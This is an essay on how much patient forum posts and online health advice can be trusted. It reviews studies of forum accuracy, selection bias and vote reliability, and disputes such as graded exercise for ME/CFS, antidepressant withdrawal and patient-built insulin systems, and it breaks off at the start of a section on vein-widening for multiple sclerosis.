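Patients sometimes write online about things they would hesitate to tell a doctor. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment*, used GPT-4.1 to classify 5,328 Reddit posts and comments about statins from January 2022 to May 2025. About 32% mentioned side effects, and the same share expressed frustration. Nearly 30% mentioned difficulty taking the drug as prescribed, including 10% that mentioned stopping it. As factors in decisions, 52% mentioned laboratory results and 38% mentioned a doctor's recommendation. Guidelines came up in 26 discussions, or 0.5%.

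A pharmacy can count missed refills, but it can't tell whether a patient stopped their medication because their muscles ached or because they read that cholesterol is harmless. Patients give these reasons in their posts, and each reason calls for a different conversation. Liu and Liu cite research suggesting that patients keep such things from clinicians because they fear judgement or conflict. But their study did not compare the posts with medical records, so it can't show how much of this doctors already knew.

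Posts are much weaker evidence that statins cause the symptoms. Blinded trials, in which participants don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, suggest that statins cause only a small increase in muscle symptoms, and that most of the muscle symptoms people report while taking them have other causes. In one large trial, muscle complaints became more frequent once participants knew what they were taking. This fits a nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm develop symptoms or blame the drug for aches they would have had anyway. Their pain is real, and the report "my legs hurt after I started the statin" can be true even if the statin didn't cause the pain.

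For some people the medical claim is also true, because statins do damage muscle in a minority of patients, including some who have particular gene variants or take an interacting drug. An assistant that relied only on the trial average might wrongly reassure one of these patients, and one trained mainly on Reddit posts might encourage many others to stop taking a useful drug.

The 32% counts discussions of side effects, so it doesn't measure how often they occurred. Some of those people may only have been worried about side effects. Someone said explicitly that they had had none in just 17 of the 5,328. As on withdrawal forums, people without problems have little reason to post.

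### Who posts, and what that does to the numbers

Patients' posts can make a drug's severe effect look far more common than it is, even when every post is accurate, if people who suffer the effect are more likely to post. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug and 100 of them suffer a severe effect. If half of those 100 post about the drug, and 5% of the other 900 do, there will be 50 accounts from people who had the effect and 45 from people who didn't. Someone who reads all 95 will find the severe effect in about 53% of them, though the true rate is 10%.

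In general, if a fraction $p$ of users have the effect, a fraction $a$ of those people post, and a fraction $b$ of everyone else posts, then

$$\text{share of posters with the effect} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Reading more posts doesn't help. With a million users there would be 95,000 posters, and 53% of them would still report the effect. One could work backwards to the true rate by knowing how much likelier affected people are to post, but the posts don't contain that information. The same 53% is compatible with very different drugs:

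| How likely affected people are to post, compared with others | True rate of the effect |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 53% |
| Twice as likely | 36% |
| 10 times as likely | 10% |
| 50 times as likely | 2% |

Differences in who posts can also make a drug look safer than it is. If the effect is embarrassing, or leaves people too ill to write, perhaps only 2% of the 100 affected people would post. There would then be 2 reports among 47 posters, or about 4%. Tone also differs between communities, which people visit for different reasons. On Reddit, 77% of the statin discussions in a forum where people ask doctors for advice were negative, compared with 9% in one for people who experiment with improving their own health.

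Posts can still show that an effect occurs. A few detailed reports may be enough if people who haven't read each other's posts describe the same unusual symptom, and if it goes away when they stop the drug and returns when they restart it. For a common symptom such as sore muscles, a comparison with a placebo is needed to separate the drug's effect from other causes. Neither kind of report shows how often the effect happens. An assistant that knew the drug in the example only from posts could correctly warn a new patient that some people suffer a severe effect, but it would overstate the risk more than fivefold if it said that about half do.

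## How accurate the advice in patient forums is

Patient groups contain a lot of bad medical information, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from before November 2023 and found more evidence of poor information than of good. The review included only 14 articles out of 3,136 search results, and four of those were themselves reviews. Five of the 14 looked only for misinformation, so they were very unlikely to find good advice. Some also covered social media in general, including rumours about COVID-19 vaccines, which have little to do with people discussing an illness they share.

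Results were worst for long-term and life-threatening conditions, such as cancer, heart failure and sickle cell disease. Groups for endometriosis, glaucoma and microtia (a malformed outer ear) had little misinformation, although some people in glaucoma groups recommended unproven eye drops or marijuana. Two of the reviews put diabetes among the most worrying topics, but a study that had people rate actual diabetes threads found them reasonably good. Treadgold and colleagues also report that members often corrected false claims, by replying directly or posting the right information later.

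### What the individual studies found

The most favourable result comes from *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016). Seventeen assessors, eight of them doctors, rated 25 threads about diabetes, HIV and chickenpox from Reddit, the parents' site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They gave each thread five scores, from 1 (best) to 5, for accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and how useful the person asking would find it. Cole and colleagues added up the scores and sorted the totals into four bands. Of 78 complete assessments, 25 fell in the best band, 38 in the second, 12 in the third and 3 in the worst.

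That puts 81% in the better two bands, but doesn't mean 81% of the advice was true, because sensible and useful replies could make up for a factual mistake. On accuracy alone, assessors rated a thread somewhat or very inaccurate in 11 of 79 assessments (14%).

Parents' forums also did fairly well. Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, checked six months of advice on BabyCenter and What to Expect against four reference works that summarise medical evidence for clinicians. On BabyCenter, the evidence at least partly supported 54.1% of the advice and at least partly contradicted 16.2%. The figures for What to Expect were 47.2% and 6.3%. Farrell found no evidence either way for about a quarter of the advice on each site, often because it concerned little-studied natural remedies. Of the advice that the evidence either supported or contradicted,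 77% on BabyCenter and 88% on What to Expect was at least partly supported. Farrell also cites a study of a forum for retired people with type 2 diabetes, where 74% of the advice fully agreed with guidelines and 9% was inaccurate or potentially misleading.

Forums do worse when the problem might be serious. Kamiński, Borger and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems*, graded 3,550 replies on a Polish forum about digestive complaints. They judged 35.4% "rational", meaning medically justifiable, 19.5% neutral and 4.4% harmful. The other 40.6% didn't address the person's problem. In 159 of the threads with relevant answers, the person had mentioned an alarm symptom, such as blood in the stool or weight loss, which can be a sign of cancer. At least one reply was harmful in 26% of those threads, compared with about 4% of the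 other answered threads. Part of this gap exists because Kamiński and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it overlooked an alarm symptom.

Forum advice about heart failure and sickle cell disease looks even less accurate. Farnood, Johnston and Mair (2022), in *An analysis of the diagnostic accuracy and peer-to-peer health information*, examined 298 replies about diagnosis from ten heart failure forums. Only 5% matched British guidelines and another 6% had good support elsewhere, while 10% were potentially harmful, including replies that told someone they had a condition when the evidence didn't support it. Slick, Bodas and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of online medical information*, coded a month of posts in two Facebook groups for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Of the 173 medical posts, 55.1% included inaccurate information. According to Treadgold and colleagues,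 the mistakes concerned pain management, natural supplements and the drug hydroxyurea, among other things.

Knoepke, Slack and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*, found more mixed results among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that can shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. Half of 82 pieces of advice were generally appropriate and 24% were inappropriate for most patients. General advice tended to be better than specific advice, which is a problem because, as Knoepke and colleagues point out, patients usually go online with very specific questions. Advice to make sure that the surgeon and anaesthetist knew about the device was right, for example, while advice to start or stop a particular drug or vitamin was often inappropriate or controversial. Members also tended to understate the risks of procedures and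 overstate those of everyday electrical gadgets.

| Study | What the researchers graded | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Whole threads | 81% in the better two of four bands | 4% in the worst band |
| Farrell | Replies with advice, on two sites | 54% and 47% supported | 16% and 6% contradicted |
| Kamiński and colleagues | All replies | 35% rational | 4% harmful |
| Farnood and colleagues | Replies about diagnosis | 11% fully or partly evidence-based | 10% potentially harmful |
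| Slick and colleagues | Medical posts | 45% accurate | 55% included an inaccuracy |
| Knoepke and colleagues | Pieces of advice | 50% appropriate | 24% inappropriate |

Missing information seems to be a more common problem than false information. Cole's assessors rated threads incomplete in 23% of assessments and inaccurate in 14%. *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms* (Siuda and Matuszewski, 2026) found a similar pattern on Hyperreal, a Polish forum mainly about illegal drugs. Four psychiatrists graded 25 posts on 13 questions, each worth 1 to 5 points. The posts averaged 3.55 for consistency with medical guidelines and evidence, but only 1.99 for information on dosage and 1.95 for encouraging readers to consult a specialist. The total averaged 35.67 on a scale from 13 to 65, slightly below the midpoint. Siuda and Matuszewski picked the 25 posts for variety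 from a pool of 159,145, so the scores illustrate typical gaps but can't be used to estimate what share of the forum is reliable. An accurate post can still be dangerous if it describes what a drug does but leaves out the toxic dose.

### Why the results differ so much

Some of the differences between studies come from how they graded advice to see a doctor. Kamiński and colleagues counted all such replies as rational, and they made up 615 of the 1,257 rational replies. Farnood and colleagues classed replies that only referred people to a clinician or another source as "opinion", two levels below good evidence, and 46% of their replies fell into this group. If we count those as good advice, the share of good replies on the heart failure forums rises from 11% to 57%. If we instead stop counting referrals to doctors as rational in Kamiński's study, the rational share of relevant replies falls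 from 60% to 30%. Most of the apparent gap between the two studies therefore comes from how they graded this common and usually sensible advice. Under either rule, 10% of the heart failure replies were potentially harmful.

The unit that researchers count matters too. Suppose 5% of individual claims are false and errors are independent. The chance that a text with $n$ claims contains at least one error is

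$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This gives 19% for a post with four claims and 64% for a thread with twenty. Slick and colleagues failed any post that included inaccurate information, so their 55% doesn't mean that 55% of the claims in those groups were false. Rating a whole thread can instead raise the score, because an assessor may forgive a mistake that someone else corrects later. Cole's assessors read the full discussions, which probably raised the scores.

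Assessors also disagree with each other. In one of Cole's threads, a mother wondered whether to expose her five-month-old to chickenpox to get it over with. On the combined scale, where 5 is best and 25 worst, one doctor gave the thread 10 and another gave it 23. Assessors without medical training rarely gave very poor ratings. They may have missed errors, or they may have been less confident about calling something wrong. Farrell, a librarian, was the only assessor of the advice on the parents' forums and acknowledges that a clinician's help might have been useful.

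Some of the variation is probably real. Chickenpox accounted for about half of Cole's complete assessments but for 12 of the 15 in the two worst bands. Harsher graders could explain part of this, since most assessors rated only one condition. But the one doctor who rated every thread also gave the chickenpox threads the worst scores, with an average total of 15.6, compared with 12.8 for HIV and 11.6 for diabetes. Platforms also differ. Treadgold and colleagues report that false claims about long-term diseases were especially common on Facebook, while those about vaccines and drugs were most common on Twitter. False claims about the HPV vaccine clustered in particular Reddit communities, so an average for Reddit is a poor guide to any one community.

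Moderation is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. The moderators of the Polish digestive forum rarely intervened, and 22 replies there were copies of advertisements for a probiotic brand. None of the studies in the table compared similar questions on closely and loosely moderated forums, so they can't show how many errors moderators prevent.

### When disagreement counts as an error

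Many researchers check forum advice against clinical guidelines. This works well when the guideline is right. But if they define accuracy as agreement with the guideline, they will count a patient who disagrees as wrong even when the guideline is mistaken. Years ago, members of withdrawal forums warned of severe, long-lasting symptoms, contradicting most guidelines of the time. A researcher using those guidelines would have graded the warnings as misinformation, but one using NICE's current advice would probably accept them, though not necessarily the forums' tapering schedules.

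Suppose that every question has two possible answers, the guideline is right on a fraction $g$ of them, the forum is right on a fraction $f$, and their errors are independent. Then the two agree on

$$fg + (1-f)(1-g)$$

of the questions. With a guideline that is right 90% of the time, a perfect forum would score only 90%, and a forum that is itself right 90% of the time would score 82%. The opposite mistake is also possible. Patients often repeat what their doctors told them, so the forum and the guideline can share an error, and the researcher will count it as accurate advice.

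Guidelines also differ between countries. Cole's assessors lived in the UK, where official policy in 2015 was to vaccinate only high-risk groups against chickenpox, while the United States recommended the vaccine for children in general. A grader who applied UK policy strictly would have marked down an American parent for repeating US policy. Cole's assessors don't seem to have been that strict, because none of them put the three threads about the vaccine in the worst band. The NHS began routinely offering the vaccine to young children in January 2026.

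Untested claims are also hard to grade. A lack of evidence doesn't make a claim false, but Treadgold and colleagues adopt a definition of misinformation as a claim that is "false due to a lack of scientific evidence". A forum member who insists that an untested tapering schedule works best is overconfident, but nobody has shown that the claim is wrong. Farrell kept unsupported advice separate from contradicted advice. Farnood and colleagues also had a separate group for advice that had no evidence behind it but wasn't dangerous, though they labelled it low quality. It made up 23% of replies.

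They gave the same label to replies that drew on personal experience without other evidence. Siuda and Matuszewski's questionnaire likewise awarded points for not being too anecdotal. That makes sense for a medical claim, but an experience report is supposed to be personal. "I was exhausted for a month after my operation" may be true and useful to someone planning time off work. A low score would show only that it is a personal account, not whether it is accurate.

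The standard tools for assessing health information are poorly suited to forums. Treadgold and colleagues found that researchers relied on checklists designed for leaflets and websites. The criteria in one of them, DISCERN, include having clear aims, listing sources and describing the benefits and risks of each treatment. Almost any short reply from one patient to another would fail these criteria, even if it were correct.

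Knoepke and colleagues handled this better because they didn't automatically count advice on an open question as wrong. Besides appropriate and inappropriate advice, they had categories for controversial advice (6%) and advice that lacked enough context to judge (20%). For example, members disagreed about whether surgeons should remove a defibrillator's old wires or leave them in place, so the researchers labelled one member's insistence on removal controversial rather than inappropriate. Advice about a device's settings often lacked context because it suited some patients and not others. Sorting advice into the four categories still depended on the researchers' judgement.

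Guidelines are still a reasonable starting point for judging forum advice, because later research is unlikely to confirm most of the advice that contradicts them. Someone who tells a stranger not to worry about blood in their stool, for example, is wrong. Guidelines are least reliable as a standard for conditions where patients have long disputed them, because there are many disagreements and the guideline is more likely to change.

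### Whether votes track accuracy

Many forums let members vote on replies. Votes would be a convenient guide to accuracy if true replies ranked higher, but researchers have hardly tested whether they do. In a direct test, experts would grade high-voted and low-voted replies to the same questions without seeing the votes.

*Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to such a test. It used 300 posts from two Reddit forums in which someone had uploaded a photo of a skin problem and wanted a diagnosis. For each post, the researchers selected the most upvoted comment that named a condition. Three dermatologists then gave their own diagnoses and graded the comment. In 31% of cases, the comment's diagnosis matched none of theirs. On average, they rated the comments 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.33 out of 5 for being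 misleading or dangerous, where 5 is worst.

That result is weaker evidence against votes than it seems, because the dermatologists themselves all agreed on only 52.3% of cases, since the photos were often poor and the histories short. A fourth dermatologist would sometimes have matched none of the other three either. The dermatologists could also see the Reddit comment when they made their diagnosis, which may have biased them towards it. Most importantly, nobody graded the lower-voted comments, so we can't tell whether the top comments were much better than the rest or no better at all.

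*Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* (To, Horak and colleagues, 2024) reports noticing no obvious misinformation in 286 popular Reddit posts, and their comments, about conditions such as epilepsy and scoliosis in children. The researchers didn't systematically check the claims or compare the posts with unpopular ones. In Cole's study of three sites, Reddit received the most top scores but also the most bottom scores. Votes on Reddit affect which replies people see first, but the study can't isolate the effect of voting because the Reddit threads covered different questions from those on the other sites.

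"Helpful" votes seem to reflect whether a reply contains information. *The Role of Emotions in Informational Support Question-Response Pairs* (2024) reports a significant link between the two in online health communities, although such votes were scarce. But an informative reply can still be wrong. *People on Drugs* (2017) used the "thanks" that members of a health forum received as a rough measure of helpfulness, and warns that thanks don't guarantee that what they wrote was correct, because people give thanks for many reasons. Sociability is probably one of them. *Misinformation in Italian Online Mental Health Communities During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a study of 500 posts with 6.5 million interactions, in which 28% of the posts were health misinformation. Small talk and other purely social content best predicted a response, followed by positive emotion.

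Better data exist for Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to misleading posts and vote on whether the corrections are helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) tested a method that uses language models to evaluate health notes. Of the notes that voters had rated helpful, 14.0% failed on correctness and 11.7% on relevance. The failing notes typically cited a source that didn't support them, misread the source or drew too broad a conclusion. The method disagreed with voters on only 5.5% of the notes they had rated unhelpful. The votes therefore carried some information about quality, even if well-written notes sometimes fooled people. But these users were voting on corrections, while someone on a patient forum may upvote a reply to comfort its writer.

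Many forum posts also get too few votes for their scores to mean much. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 194,678 posts on a Reddit forum for medical advice and found an average score, upvotes minus downvotes, of 2. Posts with pictures or video averaged 3.14, and those without averaged 1.55. These scores are for the questions, not the answers, but they suggest that there is little voting on the forum.

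If each voter independently has a 60% chance of preferring the more accurate of two replies, a majority of three voters will pick it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If a popular misconception lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Large vote counts help only if members are more often right than wrong about the question, and an outsider can't tell from the votes alone whether they are.

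### False statements and documented harm

A false post harms a reader only if they believe it, act on it and end up worse off as a result. Cole's assessors thought this would be rare. They called threads inaccurate in 11 of 79 assessments, but thought in only 3 that a reader might act in a way that put their health at risk. In the worst-rated thread, a parent posted a photo of a child's spots and asked whether they were chickenpox. Four of seven assessors considered the replies inaccurate, but some replies recommended seeing a doctor, and the parent later reported having done so. The mother who asked about exposing her baby to chickenpox concluded from the replies that the best age to catch it was between two and six.

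Cole and colleagues also cite earlier reviews that found few documented cases of harm from online health information. This is only weak evidence that harm is rare, because hardly anyone can document it. Suppose a man with blood in his stool reads that it's probably haemorrhoids, waits a year and then learns that he has bowel cancer. His doctor will record the cancer and perhaps the delay, but probably not the forum reply. Kamiński and colleagues say they don't know what people on the Polish forum decided to do. In their study, doctors and researchers judged whether advice was "harmful" by predicting what could follow from it. Treadgold and colleagues cite reports that false claims on social media led to deaths and hospital admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, although these claims spread far beyond patient groups.

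Counting false statements can also miss harm. In one thread in Cole's study, a person with HIV asked how others coped with depression. A GP gave the thread the lowest score for completeness because no reply encouraged the person to get the professional help the GP thought they needed. Another doctor rated the same thread more favourably.

These counts also leave out the good that forums do. In 90 of the 298 replies about diagnosis on the heart failure forums, someone told the person to see a health professional or go to hospital. If even a few people went sooner because of this advice, the benefit could outweigh a good deal of bad advice, but nobody followed them up.

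Readers of a thread can at least see that the replies disagree. The mother with the five-month-old read replies from parents who saw little harm in exposing the baby and from others who thought it dangerous, and she sided with the second group. An assistant that learned from or retrieved only one of the reassuring replies could repeat the mistake without the objections that followed.

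## Five disputes between patients and clinical guidelines

When patients and a guideline disagree, later research sometimes shows who was right. In five well-known disputes, patients reported a harm that most professionals doubted, or began using a treatment that most professionals would not provide. Researchers have tested some version of the patients' claims in all five, but two of the disputes continue.

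### Graded exercise for ME/CFS

People with ME/CFS can feel much worse after even minor physical or mental effort. NICE estimates that over 250,000 people in England and Wales have the illness, and that about a quarter of them cannot leave their home or bed. In 2007 it recommended graded exercise therapy, which it defines as finding an amount of activity the person can manage and then increasing the time spent on it in fixed steps. The therapy assumes that people stay ill partly because they have become unfit and avoid activity.

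In 2011 Tom Kindlon, an Irish patient advocate who has ME/CFS, combined surveys by patient groups and found that 51% of people who had tried graded exercise said it had made their health worse. People harmed by the therapy may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true share could be much lower.

PACE, a large British trial, seemed to contradict them. *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* (Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder, 2019) describes how researchers randomly assigned 641 patients to specialist medical care alone or to the same care plus one of three therapies. These were graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT, a talking therapy for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits) and adaptive pacing, in which patients plan their activity to stay within their limits. After a year, patients in the graded exercise and CBT groups reported less fatigue and better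 physical function than the others. Compared with specialist care alone, graded exercise lowered fatigue by 3.2 points on a 33-point scale and raised physical function by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Only 1–2% of patients in any group had a serious adverse reaction.

Patients noticed that the researchers had changed their definition of recovery after the trial began. The original plan required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the 2013 analysis of recovery required only 60. People could join the trial with a score as high as 65, so a participant could get slightly worse and still meet that part of the definition. A patient requested the data, and in 2016 a tribunal ordered the university that held it to release it. Wilshire, Kindlon and others then applied the original definition and found recovery rates of 4% with graded exercise, 7% with CBT and 3% with specialist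 care alone. The 2013 analysis had reported 22% for both graded exercise and CBT.

Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, regard a trial's registered plan as binding, and say the PACE researchers treat it as something they can improve. Changing the plan affects how many people count as recovered, but it doesn't remove the average differences in fatigue and function.

A bigger weakness is that participants knew which therapy they were getting and then rated their own health. Therapists encouraged people in the graded exercise and CBT groups to expect improvement, which could have influenced the ratings. Expectations have less effect on a walking test. In six minutes, the graded exercise group walked about 35 metres further than the group that received only specialist care, while CBT made no clear difference.

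The trial's low rate of serious reactions doesn't show that the patients' reports were false. PACE participants were well enough to travel to a clinic, and their therapists followed detailed manuals under supervision. Patients elsewhere may have been sicker or had cruder programmes. *Exploring the Effects of Qigong, Tai Chi, and Yoga on Fatigue*, a review of gentler forms of exercise, also suggests that some exercise trials don't record harms because people assume exercise is safe.

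In 2021 NICE reversed its advice on ME/CFS and told clinicians not to offer programmes with fixed increases in activity, such as graded exercise therapy. According to The Pharmacist, clinicians should also explain that CBT may help people manage their symptoms but is not a cure. A government answer on Parallel Parliament says clinicians can still consider an exercise programme in specific circumstances, if it starts at a level that doesn't worsen the person's symptoms. NICE postponed the guideline from August to October to hear objections from professional bodies. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an analysis of Twitter posts, found that some people credited the new advice to years of campaigning by patients.

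Many clinicians still defend the earlier advice. In 2023, White, Abbey and colleagues listed eight objections in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, whose 51 authors include three leaders of the PACE trial. One objection is to the definition of the illness. The NICE committee required that symptoms get worse after exertion. Many older trials had not required this, so the committee judged them a poor fit for the question and lowered its certainty in them. White and colleagues also object that the committee gave surveys and interviews more weight than trials when it assessed harm, and that it recommended energy management without research to support it. *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* gives this last objection some support, describing the evidence for pacing as ambiguous.

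The two sides disagree about what graded exercise therapy is. Alastair Miller, a physician and one of the 51 authors, told The Independent that most clinics had always tailored increases in activity to the person. Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025) reply in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* that the trial's own manual for therapists shows fixed increases. They also argue that doctors in the 1990s, not NICE, redefined the illness. If clinics varied, some patients could have had the flexible therapy that Miller describes while others had the rigid one that NICE rejects.

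Reviewers who use similar methods have also reached different conclusions. In a review for Cochrane, an international medical evidence network, Larun and colleagues (2019) concluded that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue at the end of treatment, but could not tell whether it causes serious harm. The chair of the NICE committee and three colleagues defended the guideline in 2024, and its recommendation against graded exercise still stands. A better trial would include only people who get worse after exertion, measure their activity with a device and ask everyone about harms in the same way. Patients have good grounds for caution, but nobody will know how many people the therapy harms until someone runs such a trial.

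### Antidepressant withdrawal

Forum members warned that antidepressant withdrawal could make people ill for years. Hengartner, Schulthess and colleagues (2020), in *Protracted withdrawal syndrome after stopping antidepressants*, analysed 69 accounts of prolonged withdrawal from a large forum. The writers had taken the drug for at least six months and had new or more intense symptoms that lasted beyond the first six weeks after stopping. At the time of their latest posts, symptoms had lasted between 5 and 166 months, with a median of 26. About 81% described emotional symptoms such as anxiety, and 75% described physical ones, including headaches, dizziness and "brain zaps", which feel like electric shocks in the head.

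Hengartner and colleagues chose these accounts because the symptoms had lasted, so the accounts can't show how often that happens. Adele Framer, one of the four authors, founded SurvivingAntidepressants.org. APM Reports' *After quitting antidepressants, some people suffer surprising, lingering symptoms* (2025) cites an analysis of patient narratives in which long-term withdrawal lasted eight years on average. But in Hengartner's analysis, eight years was the average time people had taken the drug, and withdrawal had lasted about three.

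Doctors often told these patients that their depression or anxiety had returned. That suspicion is reasonable because withdrawal and relapse share symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, but relapse doesn't easily explain brain zaps. A psychiatry-trained writer for the National Elf Service adds that many people describe feelings they had never had before taking the drug.

Official advice on antidepressant withdrawal changed in 2019. In May, the Royal College of Psychiatrists cited the experiences of patients and GPs when it asked for new guidance in *RCPsych calls on NICE to update its antidepressant withdrawal advice* (2019). NICE's 2009 guideline had called symptoms "mild" and "self-limiting" over about a week. By September, NICE had added that they vary substantially, can last for months or more and are more severe for some patients, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE amends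 depression guideline highlighting ‘severe’ and long-lasting withdrawal symptoms* (2019). National Elf Service reports that the College's president at the time said Framer's expertise had contributed to the College's later guidance on stopping antidepressants.

A newly published review also had an influence, alongside patients' accounts. Davies and Read (2019) reported that 56% of people had withdrawal symptoms, and that nearly half of those called them severe. Other researchers disputed the review, partly because it included online surveys that attract people with problems. In 2024, Henssler and colleagues published a larger review, based on 62 groups of patients from trials and other studies, with much lower figures. This led to a dispute in 2025 over how common withdrawal is.

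Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, objected that most studies in the Henssler review were not designed to measure withdrawal. In 52 of the 62 groups, researchers relied on what patients happened to mention, a clinician's judgement or an unspecified method. Patients had taken the drug for less than six months on average, and the most common observation period was two weeks. Companies had definitely or probably funded the studies that supplied 96% of the participants. Moncrieff and colleagues kept only the five studies in which researchers had asked about symptoms systematically, and got a rate of 55%. With only 601 participants, the confidence interval ran from 31% to 81%.

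Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, replied that this reanalysis discarded 97% of the patients and had no placebo comparison. People who stop a placebo also report symptoms, because headaches and poor sleep are common and because of the nocebo effect. In one trial, 44% of those who stopped a placebo reported symptoms on the standard checklist. Baethge and colleagues also corrected the errors that Moncrieff and colleagues had found in their own data, and still got 31%.

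These are the main estimates:

| What researchers counted | After stopping the drug | In the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Any symptom, Henssler's review | 31% | 17% (placebo) |
| Any symptom, Moncrieff and colleagues | 55% | None |
| Four or more symptoms, *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* | 50% | 21% |
| Severe symptoms, Henssler's review | 3% | Under 1% (placebo) |

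A small controlled study from 2025, which used a threshold of four or more symptoms, estimated the rate of withdrawal at 29%. This was the difference between its two groups, but the margin of error ran from 8% to 72%.

A third review, of 50 trials and 17,828 people, found only one extra symptom on average after stopping antidepressants. Rey, in *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms*, quotes the review's lead author as saying that this should reassure the public. But an average can hide a badly affected minority. If 90% of people had no extra symptoms and 10% had ten, the average would still be one. The symptom checklist also counts mild and disabling dizziness equally. Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, object to simply subtracting the placebo rate, because a headache after stopping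 a placebo may be much milder than one after stopping an antidepressant.

The two sides also disagree about whether longer use makes withdrawal worse. Baethge and colleagues point out that none of the three recent reviews found a statistically significant link. Horowitz and colleagues answer that almost everyone in the trials had taken the drugs only briefly, so a link would be hard to see, just as a study of people in their twenties could not show that dementia becomes more common with age. They cite a survey in which people who had taken antidepressants for over two years had ten times the odds of withdrawal of those who had taken them for under six months. Only 18% of the people contacted responded. Rey mentions ANTLER, a trial in long-term users, which suggested that severe withdrawal is infrequent even in this group.

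Forum members could be right about their own illness even if the rate of severe withdrawal is low. Horowitz and colleagues count over 4 million people in the UK who have taken antidepressants for more than two years. If all of them stopped and 3% had severe withdrawal, 120,000 people would be affected, about five times the 23,740 members that SurvivingAntidepressants.org had when it became read-only in January 2026. A large forum is therefore compatible with almost any of the estimates.

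These reviews provide little evidence about symptoms that last for years, since 38 of the 50 trials in the largest one followed people for two weeks or less. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms lasting at least six weeks. One small study estimated the rate at 15%.

According to *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants*, patients also developed much of the practical knowledge about slow tapering before it started to become mainstream. NICE now recommends stopping in stages at an agreed speed. In 2022 a group of MPs complained that NICE had ignored thousands of patients and given no details of how to taper. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Draft NICE quality standard says adults stopping antidepressants should be supported* (2023) reports this complaint and a warning that forums can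 cause "significant, and often unwarranted, anxiety" about withdrawal. The complaint and the warning could both be fair, since patients can need more detailed advice and also become more afraid from reading about the worst cases.

Researchers have not shown that the very slow tapers popular on forums work better than moderately slow ones. RELEASE, an Australian trial, is testing supported tapering in general practice. In interviews reported in *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* (2026), participants who stopped typically described mild symptoms, while those who paused or gave up tended to have had worse ones, so some people evidently struggle even with support. BJGP Life's *How to safely taper and withdraw from antidepressants* discloses that Horowitz, an investigator on the trial, co-founded a company that helps people taper. He therefore has a financial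 interest in the subject, as the drug companies do.

### Insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. By the early 2010s many had a sensor that measured their glucose every few minutes and a pump that delivered insulin, but they had to work out the adjustments themselves, even at night. Some patients and parents who could program got tired of waiting for companies to connect the two devices. In 2015 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her collaborators published OpenAPS, a free design for connecting them. Every five minutes the software reads the sensor, predicts where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump, though the user still has to enter meals.

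Users reported steadier glucose and better sleep. Professionals had little evidence that the systems failed, but no regulator had checked them, and a software error could deliver a fatal dose of insulin. Clinicians also didn't know whether they would be liable if they helped a patient use one. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people against unauthorised combinations of devices after a user received too much insulin and needed medical care.

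*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of such a system in New Zealand. The researchers randomly assigned 97 children and adults to use either the automated system or a sensor and pump without automation for 24 weeks. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the automated system and fell from 58% to 55% in the other group. After adjustment for starting differences, people using the automated system spent 14 percentage points more time in range than the other group, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes more a day.

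Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but the trial was too small to rule out rare, serious harms. When none of $n$ people has an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is roughly $3/n$. Here 44 people used the automated system, so the risk over 24 weeks could have been as high as about 7%. The researchers also gave everyone the same equipment, so the trial tested the patients' algorithm more directly than it tested the systems people assemble at home.

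The dispute has largely ended. An international group of clinicians and patients published guidance in 2022 on how professionals can support people who use these systems. In 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app based on software that patients had written, and NICE recommended commercial automated systems for many people with type 1 diabetes. US regulators had approved the first commercial system in 2016, so companies were working on the same idea, but patients had a usable version earlier and showed there was demand for it.

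### Vein-widening for multiple sclerosis

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages the insulation around nerves. In 2009 the Italian surgeon Paolo Zamboni proposed that narrowed veins in the neck and chest also contribute by draining blood poorly from the brain and spinal cord. He called this condition chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency, or CCSVI. His team widened the veins of 65 patients with small balloons and reported that many improved, but the study had no control group.

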